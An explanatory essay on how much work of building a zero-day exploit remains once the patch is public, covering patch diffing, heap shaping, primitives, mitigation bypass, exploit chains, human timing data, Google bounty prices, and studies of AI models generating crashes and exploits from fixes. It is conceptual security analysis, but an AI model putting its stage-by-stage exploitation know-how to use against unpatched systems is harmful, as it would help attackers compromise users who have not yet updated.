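# How much of the difficulty of a zero-day exploit remains once the security patch is known

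## What a patch reveals and what work it leaves

A vulnerability is an error in software that lets someone make it do what its rules forbid, such as handing over another user's files or running a stranger's code. An exploit is an input or program that uses the error to do this. When maintainers learn of a vulnerability, they correct the code and publish the correction as a patch.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists. An N-day is one that they have disclosed or fixed, but that survives on machines whose owners have not updated; N is the number of days since the vulnerability became public. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks, however, reserves "zero-day" for vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a public patch, which excludes a bug that a researcher finds and quietly reports. The wider meaning suits a discussion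 of difficulty better, because finding and exploiting an unknown bug takes the same work whether or not anyone uses it in an attack.

Someone who wants to exploit an N-day can start from the patch, comparing the software before and after the fix to work out which flaw the maintainers repaired. This is called patch diffing. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of what large language models (LLMs) can do with published fixes, calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug".

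A patch helps attackers only while unpatched machines remain. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its reaching users' machines. In open-source software, the gap can begin before any update exists. *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, a Chrome for Developers note to engineers on Google's browser, measures it from when an engineer adds the fix to the public source code to when the ordinary release of Chrome includes it. The route is longer for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fix goes first into the main version, then into long-term versions, then into products such as Ubuntu and Android. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of dozens of days in many cases and more than half a year in some. Google is trying to shorten Chrome's gap with major releases every two weeks, weekly security updates and a trial of two security updates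 a week, according to a post on its Android Enterprise Community site. The post also reports that two recent versions patched 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

### From search to a reliable exploit

A hypothetical photo album program shows a caption under each picture. The picture file contains the caption and a separate number giving its length. The program reserves memory based on that number, then copies in the whole caption, whatever its actual length. Nobody has noticed that the program writes past the end of the reserved memory when a caption is longer than its stated length.

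Without a patch, an attacker must first search for the fault among perhaps a million lines of code, nearly all of them fine. Most of that effort finds nothing, and the attacker cannot tell beforehand which part will succeed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model searched the operating system OpenBSD for flaws. A thousand runs cost under $20,000, and the run that found the most serious bug cost under $50. A patch would have led an attacker straight to that bug, without the other runs. The difference between the two sums overstates the cost of the search, though, because the other runs also turned up several dozen lesser findings.

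A suspicious line or an odd crash is only a symptom, and the next task is to find the programming error that caused it. In the album, the damage from a long caption might surface minutes later, when the program closes another picture. A slightly wrong diagnosis can hide how serious a bug is. Carlini and colleagues describe a Linux kernel flaw that an automated tool reported as a bad read, because the tool raises an alarm at the first forbidden access. The code then wrote to the same wrong position, which is far more useful to an attacker than a read.

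Once the cause is clear, the researcher builds a picture file that triggers the bug and crashes the album. This proof-of-concept crash shows that the bug is real and that an outsider's input can reach it, but it does not give anyone control. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* when they explain why older tests of AI models stopped too early. Some bugs go no further than a crash. The Anthropic model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use for anything more than a crash.

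To get beyond a crash, the attacker has to control what the surplus caption overwrites. Programs take memory from a pool called the heap as they run, and the surplus overwrites whatever sits next to the caption there, which is usually nothing useful. In heap shaping, the attacker arranges the heap beforehand by making the album open and close pictures in a chosen order until something valuable sits next to the caption, such as a record of where in memory the next picture is stored.

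Now the overflow can change that record. When the album fetches the next picture, it fetches from a location the attacker chose. This turns the bug into an operation the attacker can repeat reliably, which exploit developers call a primitive. The two primitives they most want are reading and writing memory at will.

Modern systems use mitigations, which are defences that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. One common mitigation places a program's code and data at random addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can write to any address does not know which one to target. Another is the sandbox, which confines a risky component so that an attacker who controls it does not also control the rest of the machine.

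One bug is often not enough to get past all these defences. The caption bug might let an attacker write to memory but not read it. The attacker would then need a second vulnerability that leaks an address, and perhaps a third to escape the sandbox. An exploit chain joins several exploits, each of which gets past one layer of defence. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which their model combined two, three or four Linux kernel vulnerabilities to take complete control of a machine.

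The developer must still make the exploit reliable. A chain that works one time in five on the developer's computer will crash the victim's album app the other four times and perhaps alert somebody. Cheng and colleagues note that stability matters so much in exploits that people buy and sell because an attacker may get only one attempt.

In practice, developers don't always follow this order. A developer who fails to build a primitive may go back and re-examine the root cause, and a favorable bug can make a whole stage unnecessary.

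### Which stages a patch changes

Suppose the album's maintainers publish a fix that adds one line to compare the stated length with the real one and reject the file if they differ. This changes the work of attacking people who have not updated.

| Stage | Effect of the patch | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Removes it | Recognise that this change, among many, repairs a security flaw |
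| Root cause | Shortens it | Read the new check and infer what went wrong without it; harder from a binary |
| Proof-of-concept crash | Shortens it | Build a file that reaches the repaired line in the right circumstances |
| Heap shaping | Leaves it untouched | Place something useful next to the caption |
| Primitives | Leaves them untouched | Turn the overflow into repeatable reading or writing |
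| Mitigation bypass | Leaves it untouched | Defeat address randomisation and other defences |
| Chaining | Leaves it untouched | Obtain the other bugs, unless they too have public patches |
| Reliability | Leaves it untouched | Make the whole thing work on somebody else's machine |

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work in much the same place. It grades AI models on a ladder of 16 steps and treats reaching the faulty code as mostly a matter of reading the patch. It describes the hard part as getting from a crash to reusable primitives and control.

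The patch makes the crash easier to produce for two reasons. The new check shows which condition the old program failed to test, which is a strong hint about what the malicious file should contain. The attacker can also try files on both versions, and one that crashes the old version but not the new one has almost certainly hit the intended bug. A patch is less useful for flaws that appear only when two operations happen to overlap in time, because it does little to help the attacker get the timing right. When Pu and colleagues had AI agents recreate Linux kernel crashes from patches, the better agent succeeded on 29 per cent of these timing bugs and 64 per cent of the rest.

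"Untouched" is slightly too strong for the later rows, because the fix to the album shows roughly how far the caption can overflow and how much of the overflow an attacker controls. An experienced exploit developer will judge from that whether the bug is worth pursuing, which saves some wasted effort, but they still have to arrange the heap themselves.

### Commit messages, bare source code and binaries

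The most revealing form of patch is a source-code fix with its commit message, the note in which a developer explains a change to colleagues. Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, the guidance for people who repair the Firefox browser, asks developers not to mention in these notes the type of flaw, the ways to trigger it, the versions it affects or the fact that the change concerns security. Test files reveal even more, because a test that guards against the caption bug coming back would naturally be a picture with an overlong caption, which is already a proof of concept that triggers the crash.

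Pu and colleagues measured how useful the commit message was. They gave their agents the fixes for 100 Linux kernel bugs that people had exploited in a Google reward programme, and the agents had to crash the kernel as it was just before each fix. The researchers then sorted the bugs by how much the original commit message disclosed.

| What the commit message disclosed | Stronger AI model | Weaker AI model |
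|---|---|---|
| No acknowledgement of a bug that anyone could trigger | 6 of 13 (46%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| A triggerable bug, but no steps | 44 of 79 (56%) | 38 of 79 (48%) |
| A triggerable bug, with steps | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

The trend is as expected, but the groups of eight and thirteen are small, and bugs whose developers wrote out the steps may have been easier to begin with. The top row is perhaps the most informative, because the stronger model still succeeded in nearly half of the cases where the message did not mention a triggerable bug.

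A bare source diff makes the code change public without explaining it. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* says that disguising a fix's purpose used to hinder attackers, but that AI tools can now work out the root cause and trigger from most fixes and, in many cases, produce a proof of concept that shows some control. Mozilla therefore does less to disguise fixes and relies mainly on shipping them fast. It used to withhold all tests, but now advises withholding them only when a flaw is unusually hard to understand or trigger. Developers still need approval before publishing a fix for the most dangerous kind of bug, one that lets a web page's process break into the browser's main process. The request form includes a question about how easily someone could deduce the flaw from the patch.

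An attacker who has only the diffs still has some searching to do, since they must pick out the few security fixes from the stream of ordinary changes in a public code repository. Most experiments skip this step. Xiao and colleagues removed the maintainers' tests and withheld the advisory in their Firefox trials, but they gave the model the right diff, the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating.

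Binary-only updates reveal the least. A company that keeps its source code private ships only the compiled program, which lacks most of the names and comments that make code readable. Comparing two binaries yields a list of changed functions, many of which changed for reasons unrelated to security. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave an AI agent the old and new binaries from 20 Ubuntu security updates, with no source code, advisories or web pages. The agent located the repaired function in 10 of the 20 and named an acceptable type of root cause in 11, but it produced no crashes.

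In six of the ten cases where the agent missed the right function, the comparison software or the ranking of its output had already excluded it. In a seventh, the code around the function never reached the model. The 20 updates changed 1,410 functions, 496 of them in a single update that skipped several versions, so the difficulty was largely in separating the right function from unrelated changes. The agent produced no crashes partly because the rules limited it to a menu of safe tests and did not let it write its own attack files. It correctly named no vulnerability in five control updates with no known security fix, so it was not simply guessing.

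Attackers on Windows usually have more information. On the day Microsoft publishes its patches, they can get the old and new binaries, public files that match function names to addresses, and a short advisory that gives the type and severity of each bug. Xiao and colleagues gave their models all of this, along with a reconstruction of the code and a live machine to experiment on, and the strongest model triggered crashes for 18 of 21 Windows kernel flaws. The two studies differ in software, models and freedom to experiment, so comparing their results doesn't show how much an advisory helps. But lacking the source code is clearly less of an obstacle than the Ubuntu result alone would suggest.

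### Flaws with no memory to corrupt

The album bug is a memory corruption bug, which is why much of the list of stages exists. If the same album were on a website, other kinds of error would be more likely. The site might have an injection flaw, where the search box pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, so the database carries out commands typed by the visitor. Or it might have a logic flaw, where the code runs exactly as written but breaks the site's rules. For example, the page that deletes an album might not check who owns it.

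Here the patch can reveal nearly everything an attacker needs. The fix for the deletion page is one added ownership check, and anyone who reads it knows that a visitor to an unpatched site can request the deletion of somebody else's album. The exploit is just that request, so the attacker does not have to shape a heap, build a primitive or get around address randomisation. The request also tends to work the same way each time, so the attacker does not have to make it more reliable. Some work may remain when the flaw gives the attacker only part of what they want, as when an injection exposes the database but not the server it runs on.

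Logic flaws are also hard to find. Carlini and colleagues point out that automated testing tools detect flagrantly illegal operations, such as a program writing outside its memory, but not a missing ownership check. Discovery is therefore a larger share of the total work for logic flaws, and the patch removes that share. Their model nonetheless found several logic flaws, including login bypasses that let a stranger become an administrator.

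The work left after a patch depends on how much the bug gives an attacker on its own, which does not divide neatly between websites and operating systems. The same team describes a logic flaw in the Linux kernel, which by design gives ordinary programs one of its own addresses and so defeats its own address randomisation. For the same reason, Lee and Brumley do not treat results on web applications as a guide to browsers, since an agent that exploits a patched flaw in a website has not done the work that a hardened browser engine requires.

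### Which part is scarce

How much difficulty remains after a patch may depend on the target. If discovery is the hard part of zero-day work, as one view holds, a patch gives away most of what makes a zero-day valuable; if exploitation is harder, as another holds, it gives away only the easier part. The model that Carlini and colleagues tested produced evidence for both views. In the operating system FreeBSD, it found a 17-year-old flaw that was fairly simple to exploit, because the usual check on that kind of overflow was missing and FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's address. In the Linux kernel, it found numerous memory-writing flaws, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans it had not turned any of those into a remote exploit, because Linux layers its defences, and its only successful Linux exploits were for attackers who already had an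 account on the machine. Since one model and one team produced both results, the difference must lie largely in the software.

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, provides a theory behind the second view. Dullien treats the program that the developer meant to write as a machine with a definite set of states and permitted moves between them. Real software imitates that intended machine on a general-purpose computer, which can get into vastly more states than the developer had in mind. Dullien divides these states into three kinds. Sane states correspond to states of the intended machine. Transitory states occur briefly between one sane state and another. All the rest are weird states, which have no meaning for the program's purpose.

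A vulnerability, on this account, is a way of getting the computer into a weird state. The program then keeps applying its normal operations to data they weren't designed for, and each new input triggers another operation. The inputs therefore act as instructions, and the attacker uses them to program an unintended computer, which Dullien calls the weird machine. He defines exploitation as three activities: setup, or choosing the sane state to start from; instantiation, or entering the weird state; and programming, or sending the inputs that end in a breach of the security rules.

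In the album, arranging the heap is setup, the overlong caption is instantiation, and the pictures that the attacker makes the album load afterwards are the programming. The patch shows how to enter the weird state but contains neither the setup nor the attacker's program. Dullien describes a vulnerability as "an assembly language for a computer that has never been programmed before". Writing the attacker's program is hard because the instructions are an undocumented by-product of the album's code, and the attacker has to discover what each one does by study and experiment.

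Dullien illustrates the point with a toy server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and releases a secret only to someone who sends its password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so the security rule is that an attacker who sends $n$ messages should have at most an $n/2^{32}$ chance of obtaining the defender's secret, which is no better than guessing. He writes two versions of the server. One keeps its data in a plain table, and the other uses linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next. He then lets the attacker halt the server at any moment and flip any single bit of its main memory.

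An attacker can exploit the linked-list server by flipping one bit. The flip shifts an address slightly, so the server treats a secret as a password, and a few more messages extract what the defender stored. The same flip gains the attacker almost nothing against the server that uses a plain table. Dullien proves that an ordinary attacker could match any result of the flip there by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, which is tiny compared with the four billion possible passwords. The two servers do the same job and suffer the same corruption, but only one is exploitable, so the work left after a patch depends at least as much on the surrounding program as on the bug. The theory therefore also supports the third view.

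Bugs that look hard to exploit can still be exploitable. Dullien thinks most bugs in complex software can be exploited with enough preparation. He lists flaws that much of the profession wrongly judged useless to attackers, including bugs in the mail program Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips caused by faulty memory chips. Carlini and colleagues had a similar surprise with FreeBSD. From reading the source code, they might have assumed that the standard overflow check would stop an attack, but they learned otherwise when their model built the exploit.

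Dullien also doubts that mitigations hinder a persistent attacker as much as they seem to. A defence that blocks one technique forces the attacker to devise another, but the attacker may be able to reuse the new technique on the next bug in the same program. An attacker who has spent years on one browser therefore already has much of the later stages of an exploit, and a new patch may supply most of what was missing. A newcomer with the same patch still has to write nearly all of the exploit.

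## How long human experts take once they know the bug

Few exploit developers publish how long their work takes. The largest set of timings appears in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. The report studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, dating from 2002 to 2016, and the exploits that developers had built for them. RAND obtained them from a vulnerability research group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Federal Times (2017) reported that 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public.

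In the study, the median time from finding an exploitable vulnerability to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. Threatpost, a security news site, reports that developers finished 71 per cent of the exploits within 30 days and that the slowest took two and a half years.

RAND started counting after the bug had been found, so the 22 days roughly cover the work that remains once a patch is known. People who find a bug themselves usually understand it and may already have made the program crash. An equally skilled attacker who starts from the patch would probably need somewhat longer, because they must first work out what it repairs.

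A bigger problem is that the set contains only vulnerabilities that somebody managed to exploit. The timings leave out any bug the group abandoned, whether its developers dismissed it after an afternoon or worked on it for three months. The median therefore covers only successful attempts, and someone with a new patch does not yet know whether their attempt will succeed.

Suppose the group abandoned one bug for every two it exploited, say 100 failures and 200 successes. If the failures count as never finished, the median for all 300 is the time by which three-quarters of the successes were complete. Only 71 per cent of the successes were complete by day 30, so the median would rise from 22 days to more than 30. With as many failures as successes, half the bugs would never yield an exploit, and a typical time would mean very little. The real proportion of failures could be smaller than in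 either example, or much larger.

There are other reasons to think 22 days is low for a hard modern target. The earliest exploits in the set date from before Windows randomised its memory addresses. Specialist groups also tend to choose software they already know, and Dullien argues that this lets them reuse techniques from earlier bugs. However, the figure counts calendar days, and the labour may have taken less time because a developer may have had several projects under way at once. The figure is best read as evidence that professionals who chose their own targets usually needed weeks.

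### Six months from a crash to control of an iPhone

Ian Beer's attack on the iPhone took much longer, six months of 2020. Beer worked at Project Zero, the Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, and had found a memory corruption bug in the core of Apple's phone operating system that an attacker could trigger by radio. Beer (2020) begins with a proof-of-concept crash that reboots every iPhone and iPad within range without their owners touching anything. The rest of the account, roughly 30,000 words, explains how he got from that crash to running his own code on any such device nearby and stealing the owner's data.

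Beer spent those months turning one memory corruption bug into a dependable way to read and write the phone's core memory from a distance, despite defences that Apple had designed to prevent this. The security company Bitdefender quotes him as saying that the whole exploit used "just a single memory corruption vulnerability" against an iPhone 11 Pro, then Apple's flagship, and that this one bug was enough to defeat all the mitigations.

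Apple fixed the bug before it released iOS 13.5 in May 2020. Beer's six months of work in 2020 could not all have fit before the end of May, so he must have done some of it after the patch existed. He already knew the bug, so he would have learned nothing he needed from the patch. Someone else starting from Apple's update would have had to identify the flaw first, and would then have needed much the same six months.

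Six months is about eight times RAND's median but well below its maximum, so the two records are compatible. Beer's case has its own selection effect, because researchers write 30,000 words about remarkable exploits, not routine ones. He also worked alone and aimed to show how much one bug could do. A criminal with several bugs might well have chosen an easier one to exploit.

Some recent projects used AI, so they are a poor measure of how fast people work unaided. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security firm Calif, is the first part of an account of a chain of vulnerabilities that ends with the researchers running their own code deep inside Chrome. They say that AI did work that would otherwise have taken them far longer, and sometimes made a connection outside their own expertise, but that it needed experienced people to direct it and check its work.

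### Starting from bugs that everyone knows

Beer and the developers in RAND's set worked on bugs that were secret when they started. Himanshu Anand, who does not develop exploits professionally, deliberately chose a public one. *I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes a hobby project to take control of a Linux kernel through a flaw whose fix and working trigger were already available. Anand did not have to find the bug, and producing the first crash took almost no work.

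Nearly all the work was in the later stages. The flaw depended on two processors acting in a particular order, which Anand first had to trigger deliberately. This produced only a read of out-of-date memory, which was not enough to take control, and Anand failed many times before completing the exploit. Understanding the kernel also took much of the time. To understand one function, Anand often had to read five data structures, three past changes and a mailing-list discussion, and then found that the function did not matter. Anand had learned some of this background in a training class but had forgotten the details.

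The security company Theori did the same kind of work on a larger scale. Its series of articles, *Chaining N-days to Compromise All* (2024), describes an attack that starts in Chrome, inside a virtual machine, and ends on the host, the physical computer that runs the virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and people often open suspicious files in one because damage is supposed to stay inside it. The first exploit in the chain uses a known bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages.

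Control of V8 gives an attacker only one confined process. The attacker still has to escape Chrome's sandbox, take over the operating system in the virtual machine, and then break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Each exploit must also leave the machine stable enough for the next one to run. Theori's fourth article deals only with getting secret information from the host process of VMware, the virtual machine software. A later exploit needs that information to take control of the host.

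Theori's team itself discovered one of the bugs in the chain, the VMware flaw described in the fourth article. It was a variant of a flaw that STAR Labs had demonstrated at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2023. VMware patched the variant that October, so it was an N-day by the time the article appeared. Knowing about one bug can therefore shorten the search for a related, unpatched one, which the distinction between zero-days and N-days tends to obscure.

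Unlike a chain of zero-days, such a chain works only against a machine that is behind on updates for the browser, the operating system and the virtual machine software at the same time. Updating any one of them breaks the chain, and the attacker then has to find a replacement for that link.

### What Google pays for a known bug and an unknown one

If data on working times are scarce, prices might serve as a substitute. Google runs public contests in which people attack a copy of its software and prove they succeeded by retrieving a secret text called a flag. Google's *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023) dates the first contest to 2020 and notes that researchers could for the first time earn money for N-day exploits even when somebody else had found the bug. We can therefore compare what one buyer pays for an exploit with and without a new vulnerability.

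In kernelCTF, the Linux contest, Google pays a base reward of $21,337 for an exploit against its main target, a recent long-term version of the kernel. Google adds $10,000 if the exploit works in at least 90 per cent of runs, $20,000 if it does not use user namespaces (a Linux feature that lets ordinary programs reach more of the kernel's code), and $20,000 if the bug is a zero-day. Google pays up to $21,000 for a second target, the kernel it uses in its cloud, with no zero-day bonus.

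The rules mention older kernel versions, but recent awards fit these amounts. gHale (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* that a team at Seoul National University received $92,337 for a flaw known as Bad Epoll. SecurityWeek's *15-Year-Old Linux Vulnerability ‘GhostLock’ Earns Researchers $92k From Google* reported that Nebula Security received the same sum for another flaw. That sum equals the full zero-day reward on the main target plus the $21,000 for the cloud kernel.

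SecurityWeek reported that v8CTF, the contest for Chrome's JavaScript engine, paid $10,000 for a valid exploit under its 2023 rules, whether or not the bug was new. Someone who had also discovered the bug could claim a separate reward from Chrome's ordinary bug programme, worth up to $180,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*.

| What Google rewards | One-day exploit | Zero-day exploit | Ratio |
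|---|---|---|---|
| kernelCTF main target, no other bonus | $21,337 | $41,337 | 1.94 |
| kernelCTF main target, reliable and without user namespaces | $51,337 | $71,337 | 1.39 |
| The same, plus the cloud kernel | $72,337 | $92,337 | 1.28 |
| kernelCTF cloud kernel alone | $21,000 | $21,000 | 1.00 |
| v8CTF exploit reward alone (2023) | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1.00 |
| v8CTF plus the highest Chrome bug reward (2023) | $10,000 | $190,000 | 19.00 |

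For a polished exploit on the main kernel target, the ratio is about 1.4. Taken literally, that means finding the bug is $20,000 of the $71,337, or 28 per cent of the job, and building the exploit is the rest. But the same company's Chrome rewards suggest nearly the reverse, at least for the most valuable bugs. The differences between browsers and kernels are surely too small to explain ratios ranging from 1 to 19.

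Much of the range comes from differences in what Google wants to pay for. Google (2023) introduced kernelCTF to "better align incentives with our areas of interest", namely the newest kernel and Google's own experimental mitigations. Chrome's bug programme aims to get bugs fixed, so it pays for discovery. In kernelCTF, Google mainly wants to see how people exploit bugs, and a known bug serves that purpose almost as well as a new one. The $20,000 for a zero-day equals the bonus for avoiding user namespaces, but this doesn't show that the two are equally hard. In an earlier version of the contest, Google (2021) paid $31,337 for exploiting a patched bug and offered the same higher reward, up to $50,337 (1.6 times as much), for using either an unpatched bug or a new exploit technique.

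The two contests define a zero-day differently. In kernelCTF, the bug must have no fix in the main version of Linux and no public disclosure of any kind, so a bug that an automated testing tool has reported publicly counts as a one-day even if nobody has fixed it. In v8CTF, an exploit counts as a zero-day if the person who submits it also reported the bug.

Competition distorts the comparison further. Only the first exploit for each version of the main kernel target earns the base reward, and Anand's entry came after somebody else's. Anyone can start work on a public bug, so a one-day developer risks finishing an exploit and not earning that reward. The finder of a zero-day faces less risk because the rules protect them for seven days if a rival submits the same bug after it becomes public. A developer who accounted for the risk of being too late would value the one-day reward at less than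 its face amount, which makes the effective gap wider than 1.4.

Prices also move when the supply of bugs changes. In 2026, Google announced changes that could lower its payouts for individual bugs, amid what SecurityWeek described as a surge of AI-based reports. In October it partially reversed its cuts to Chrome rewards and quadrupled the base rates for memory safety bugs (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). Cheaper discovery may well have prompted the cuts, so prices partly reflect effort, but they can lag far behind it. In November, OpenAI reported AI-built exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws at roughly $1,280 each (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*), a small fraction of the kernelCTF rewards. RAND had noticed a similar gap years earlier. Its report, as quoted by Threatpost, said that costs such as test equipment and adapting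 an exploit to several versions, along with the premium for scarcity and demand, can raise the price of a zero-day dramatically.

Some kernel exploit developers accept posted rewards of tens of thousands of dollars for a one-day, which fits weeks or a few months of skilled labour better than several years. This bound is loose because some of them, like Anand, do the work partly for fun.

### Days until an attack

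Discussions of patching often cite another measure, time to exploit, which is the number of days between a vulnerability's disclosure or patch and the first known exploit or attack. The security company Mandiant analysed 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 of them took a month or more to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues cite this result as evidence that patch diffing used to be slow. On its face, it makes exploit development look slower than it does in RAND's data, since 36 per cent of Mandiant's cases took less than a month, whereas 71 per cent of RAND's exploits were developed within 30 days.

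Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 published exploits in Exploit Database, a public archive, to known vulnerabilities. Fourteen per cent appeared before the vendor's patch, 23 per cent within a week after it and 50 per cent within a month after it. On average, an exploit appeared 37 days after the patch.

These delays are longer than the time spent building the exploit. An attacker may not start on the day of the patch, because they are busy with another target or have an easier way in, such as stolen passwords. A flaw in obscure software can go unexploited for a year before anyone tries. Xiao and colleagues point out that, besides a working exploit, a campaign requires finding vulnerable machines, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The recorded date is also the day somebody noticed the attack, which may be long after the first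 victim was hit.

Other effects make the delay shorter than the time it took to build the exploit. The person who discovered a bug may have spent months on an exploit and, out of courtesy to the vendor, published it only the day after the patch. Unit 42's data would count that as a one-day delay. The 14 per cent of exploits that appeared before the patch would have negative delays, which cannot be the time it took to build them.

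In two famous cases that Xiao and colleagues use to illustrate the old pace, the time between patch and attack is a poor measure of how long the exploit took to develop. One is WannaCry, a worm that disabled computers in British hospitals and many other organisations in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's patch. It spread using EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, which existed before the patch and which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked four weeks before the worm appeared. Someone else had already done the hardest part for WannaCry's makers, so the 59 days do not measure how long it takes to turn the patch into an exploit.

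Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, got its first public exploit about two weeks after the fix, although attackers had been secretly using the flaw since before the fix. An outsider who started from the patch therefore needed at most about two weeks to build the exploit. That figure is a poor guide to browsers or phones, because Citrix Bleed leaked memory containing the login tokens of people who were already signed in. An attacker could reuse a token without building any of the later stages that took Beer six months.

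## From a patch to a crash: automatic tools in 2008 and AI agents in 2026

Records of human work seldom separate the time spent understanding a patch from the time spent on everything after it. Automatic tools make the two easier to separate, because researchers can give a tool only the patch and measure how long it takes to crash the unpatched program. The first public demonstration seems to have come in 2008, from software that turned machine code into equations. By 2026, researchers were running the same kind of test with AI agents.

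### Solving for an input that fails the new check

Many vulnerabilities exist because a program accepts input that it should reject, and maintainers usually fix them by adding the missing check. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) uses the added check to generate exploits, because an input that fails it will probably cause trouble in the old version. In the photo album, that input would be a picture with an overlong caption.

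The tool searched for an input that would make the old program break a safety rule but would be safe in the patched one. It worked on compiled programs, without source code. It compared the two versions and listed the checks that appeared only in the new one. For each check, it wrote a formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it. A solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a formula, then searched for such an input. Finally, the tool ran the old program on the result, under a monitor that raised an alarm if the program broke the safety rule.

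Brumley and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that reads a 32-bit number $x$, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. Numbers of this kind wrap round to zero after $2^{32}-1$, so a very large $x$ makes the program reserve almost nothing. The patch adds a check that the sum $s$ is greater than $x$. For even numbers, the solver therefore has to satisfy

$$x \bmod 2 = 0,\qquad s = (x+2) \bmod 2^{32},\qquad s \le x.$$

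The only even number that works is $2^{32}-2$, and the formula for odd numbers gives $2^{32}-3$ and $2^{32}-1$. Someone trying numbers at random would need over a billion attempts on average to hit one of the three, but the solver can derive them from the check.

In a real program, thousands of routes may lead to the check. The researchers could record the program handling an ordinary input and describe only that route, which keeps the formula small but produces no exploit if no input on that route can fail the check. They could also describe every route, but that may exhaust the solver's memory. They compromised by following the recording as far as the flawed function and then considering all the routes inside it. For two of the five flaws they tested, only this combination produced an exploit. For one of those two, the solver took about 20 seconds on a formula covering 496 routes and ran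 out of memory on one covering 10,416.

All five flaws were in Microsoft software.

| Flawed component | Effect of the generated input | Comparing versions | Fastest generation of an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory routine used by Internet Explorer | Crash, then control after repeated launches | 371.9 s | 5.7 s |
| Web server filter that hides private folders | Reads the hidden files | 16.6 s | 11.6 s |
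| Network code for group messages | Freezes the whole machine | 157.1 s | 29.1 s |
| Windows graphics routine | Crash, then control after repeated launches | 109.0 s | 10.3 s |
| PNG image reader | Crash, then control after repeated launches | 27.1 s | 104.3 s |

The whole process took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, and in four of the five cases the comparison took longer than generating the input. These times cover only the relevant check. If the tool had followed a simple rule of starting with the least-changed functions, it would have tried that check first in four cases and third in the Internet Explorer case, so trying the wrong checks would have added little time.

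The method is narrower than the title suggests, because it needs a patch that adds a check. If the album's maintainers had fixed their bug by reserving enough memory for the caption's real length, the new version would have no added check for an input to fail, so the solver would have no condition to work from. Brumley and colleagues exclude such fixes.

### What counted as an exploit in 2008

Brumley and colleagues define an exploit as any input that breaks the monitor's safety rule. They chose this definition partly because it "does not presuppose a particular attack goal". Someone who doesn't yet know what the patch repairs cannot know whether the flaw could give control or only leak a file. But an input that only crashes the program also meets the definition, and the tool first produced inputs of this kind for the three memory corruption flaws.

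A practitioner objected to this in Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from a company that built exploits from patches a couple of times a month. The post divides the job into five steps:

1. Find the differences between the two versions.
2. Work out which values make the changed function misbehave.
3. Build a file or network packet that delivers those values to the function.
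4. Turn the bug into running code.
5. Adapt the result to other versions of the target.

On this account, the tool automated only the second step, which rarely takes more than a couple of minutes by hand. The writer found the third step the hardest. The fourth was easy about half the time with existing frameworks, but otherwise could take several days.

The objection is right that finding a trigger is a small part of the job, but it understates what the tool did. In several tests, the formula covered the whole path from an incoming packet or web request to the new check, so the solver produced a complete input, which accomplished some of the third step as well. This was possible because the recordings started from ordinary inputs that already reached the relevant code. The Internet Explorer recording, for example, was of a harmless web page that called the flawed routine, so whoever picked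 that page had already done part of the work that the practitioner found hardest.

The researchers also went beyond crashes. With the Internet Explorer and graphics flaws, they could choose what to overwrite, but the right address depended on how the program's memory was laid out, so they chose to "repeatedly launch the attack until we achieve a successful control hijack". This suits only targets that an attacker can crash many times without consequence, and the generation times in the table do not include these repeated attempts. Of the other two inputs, the one that read hidden files was already a finished exploit, and the one that froze the machine did all that its flaw allowed.

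Errata Security did not find the result reassuring. It said the chances were "pretty good" that somebody would have a working exploit for a major new vulnerability within 24 hours of the patch, because people working by hand were already that fast.

### AI agents that start from a Linux fix

Pu and colleagues tested the same step much more broadly with their system, K-REPRO. They used 100 Linux kernel bugs and did not limit the selection to bugs whose fixes added a check. An AI agent started from each fix and could read the source code, write and run test programs, and inspect the kernel's memory with a debugger, but it could not search the internet.

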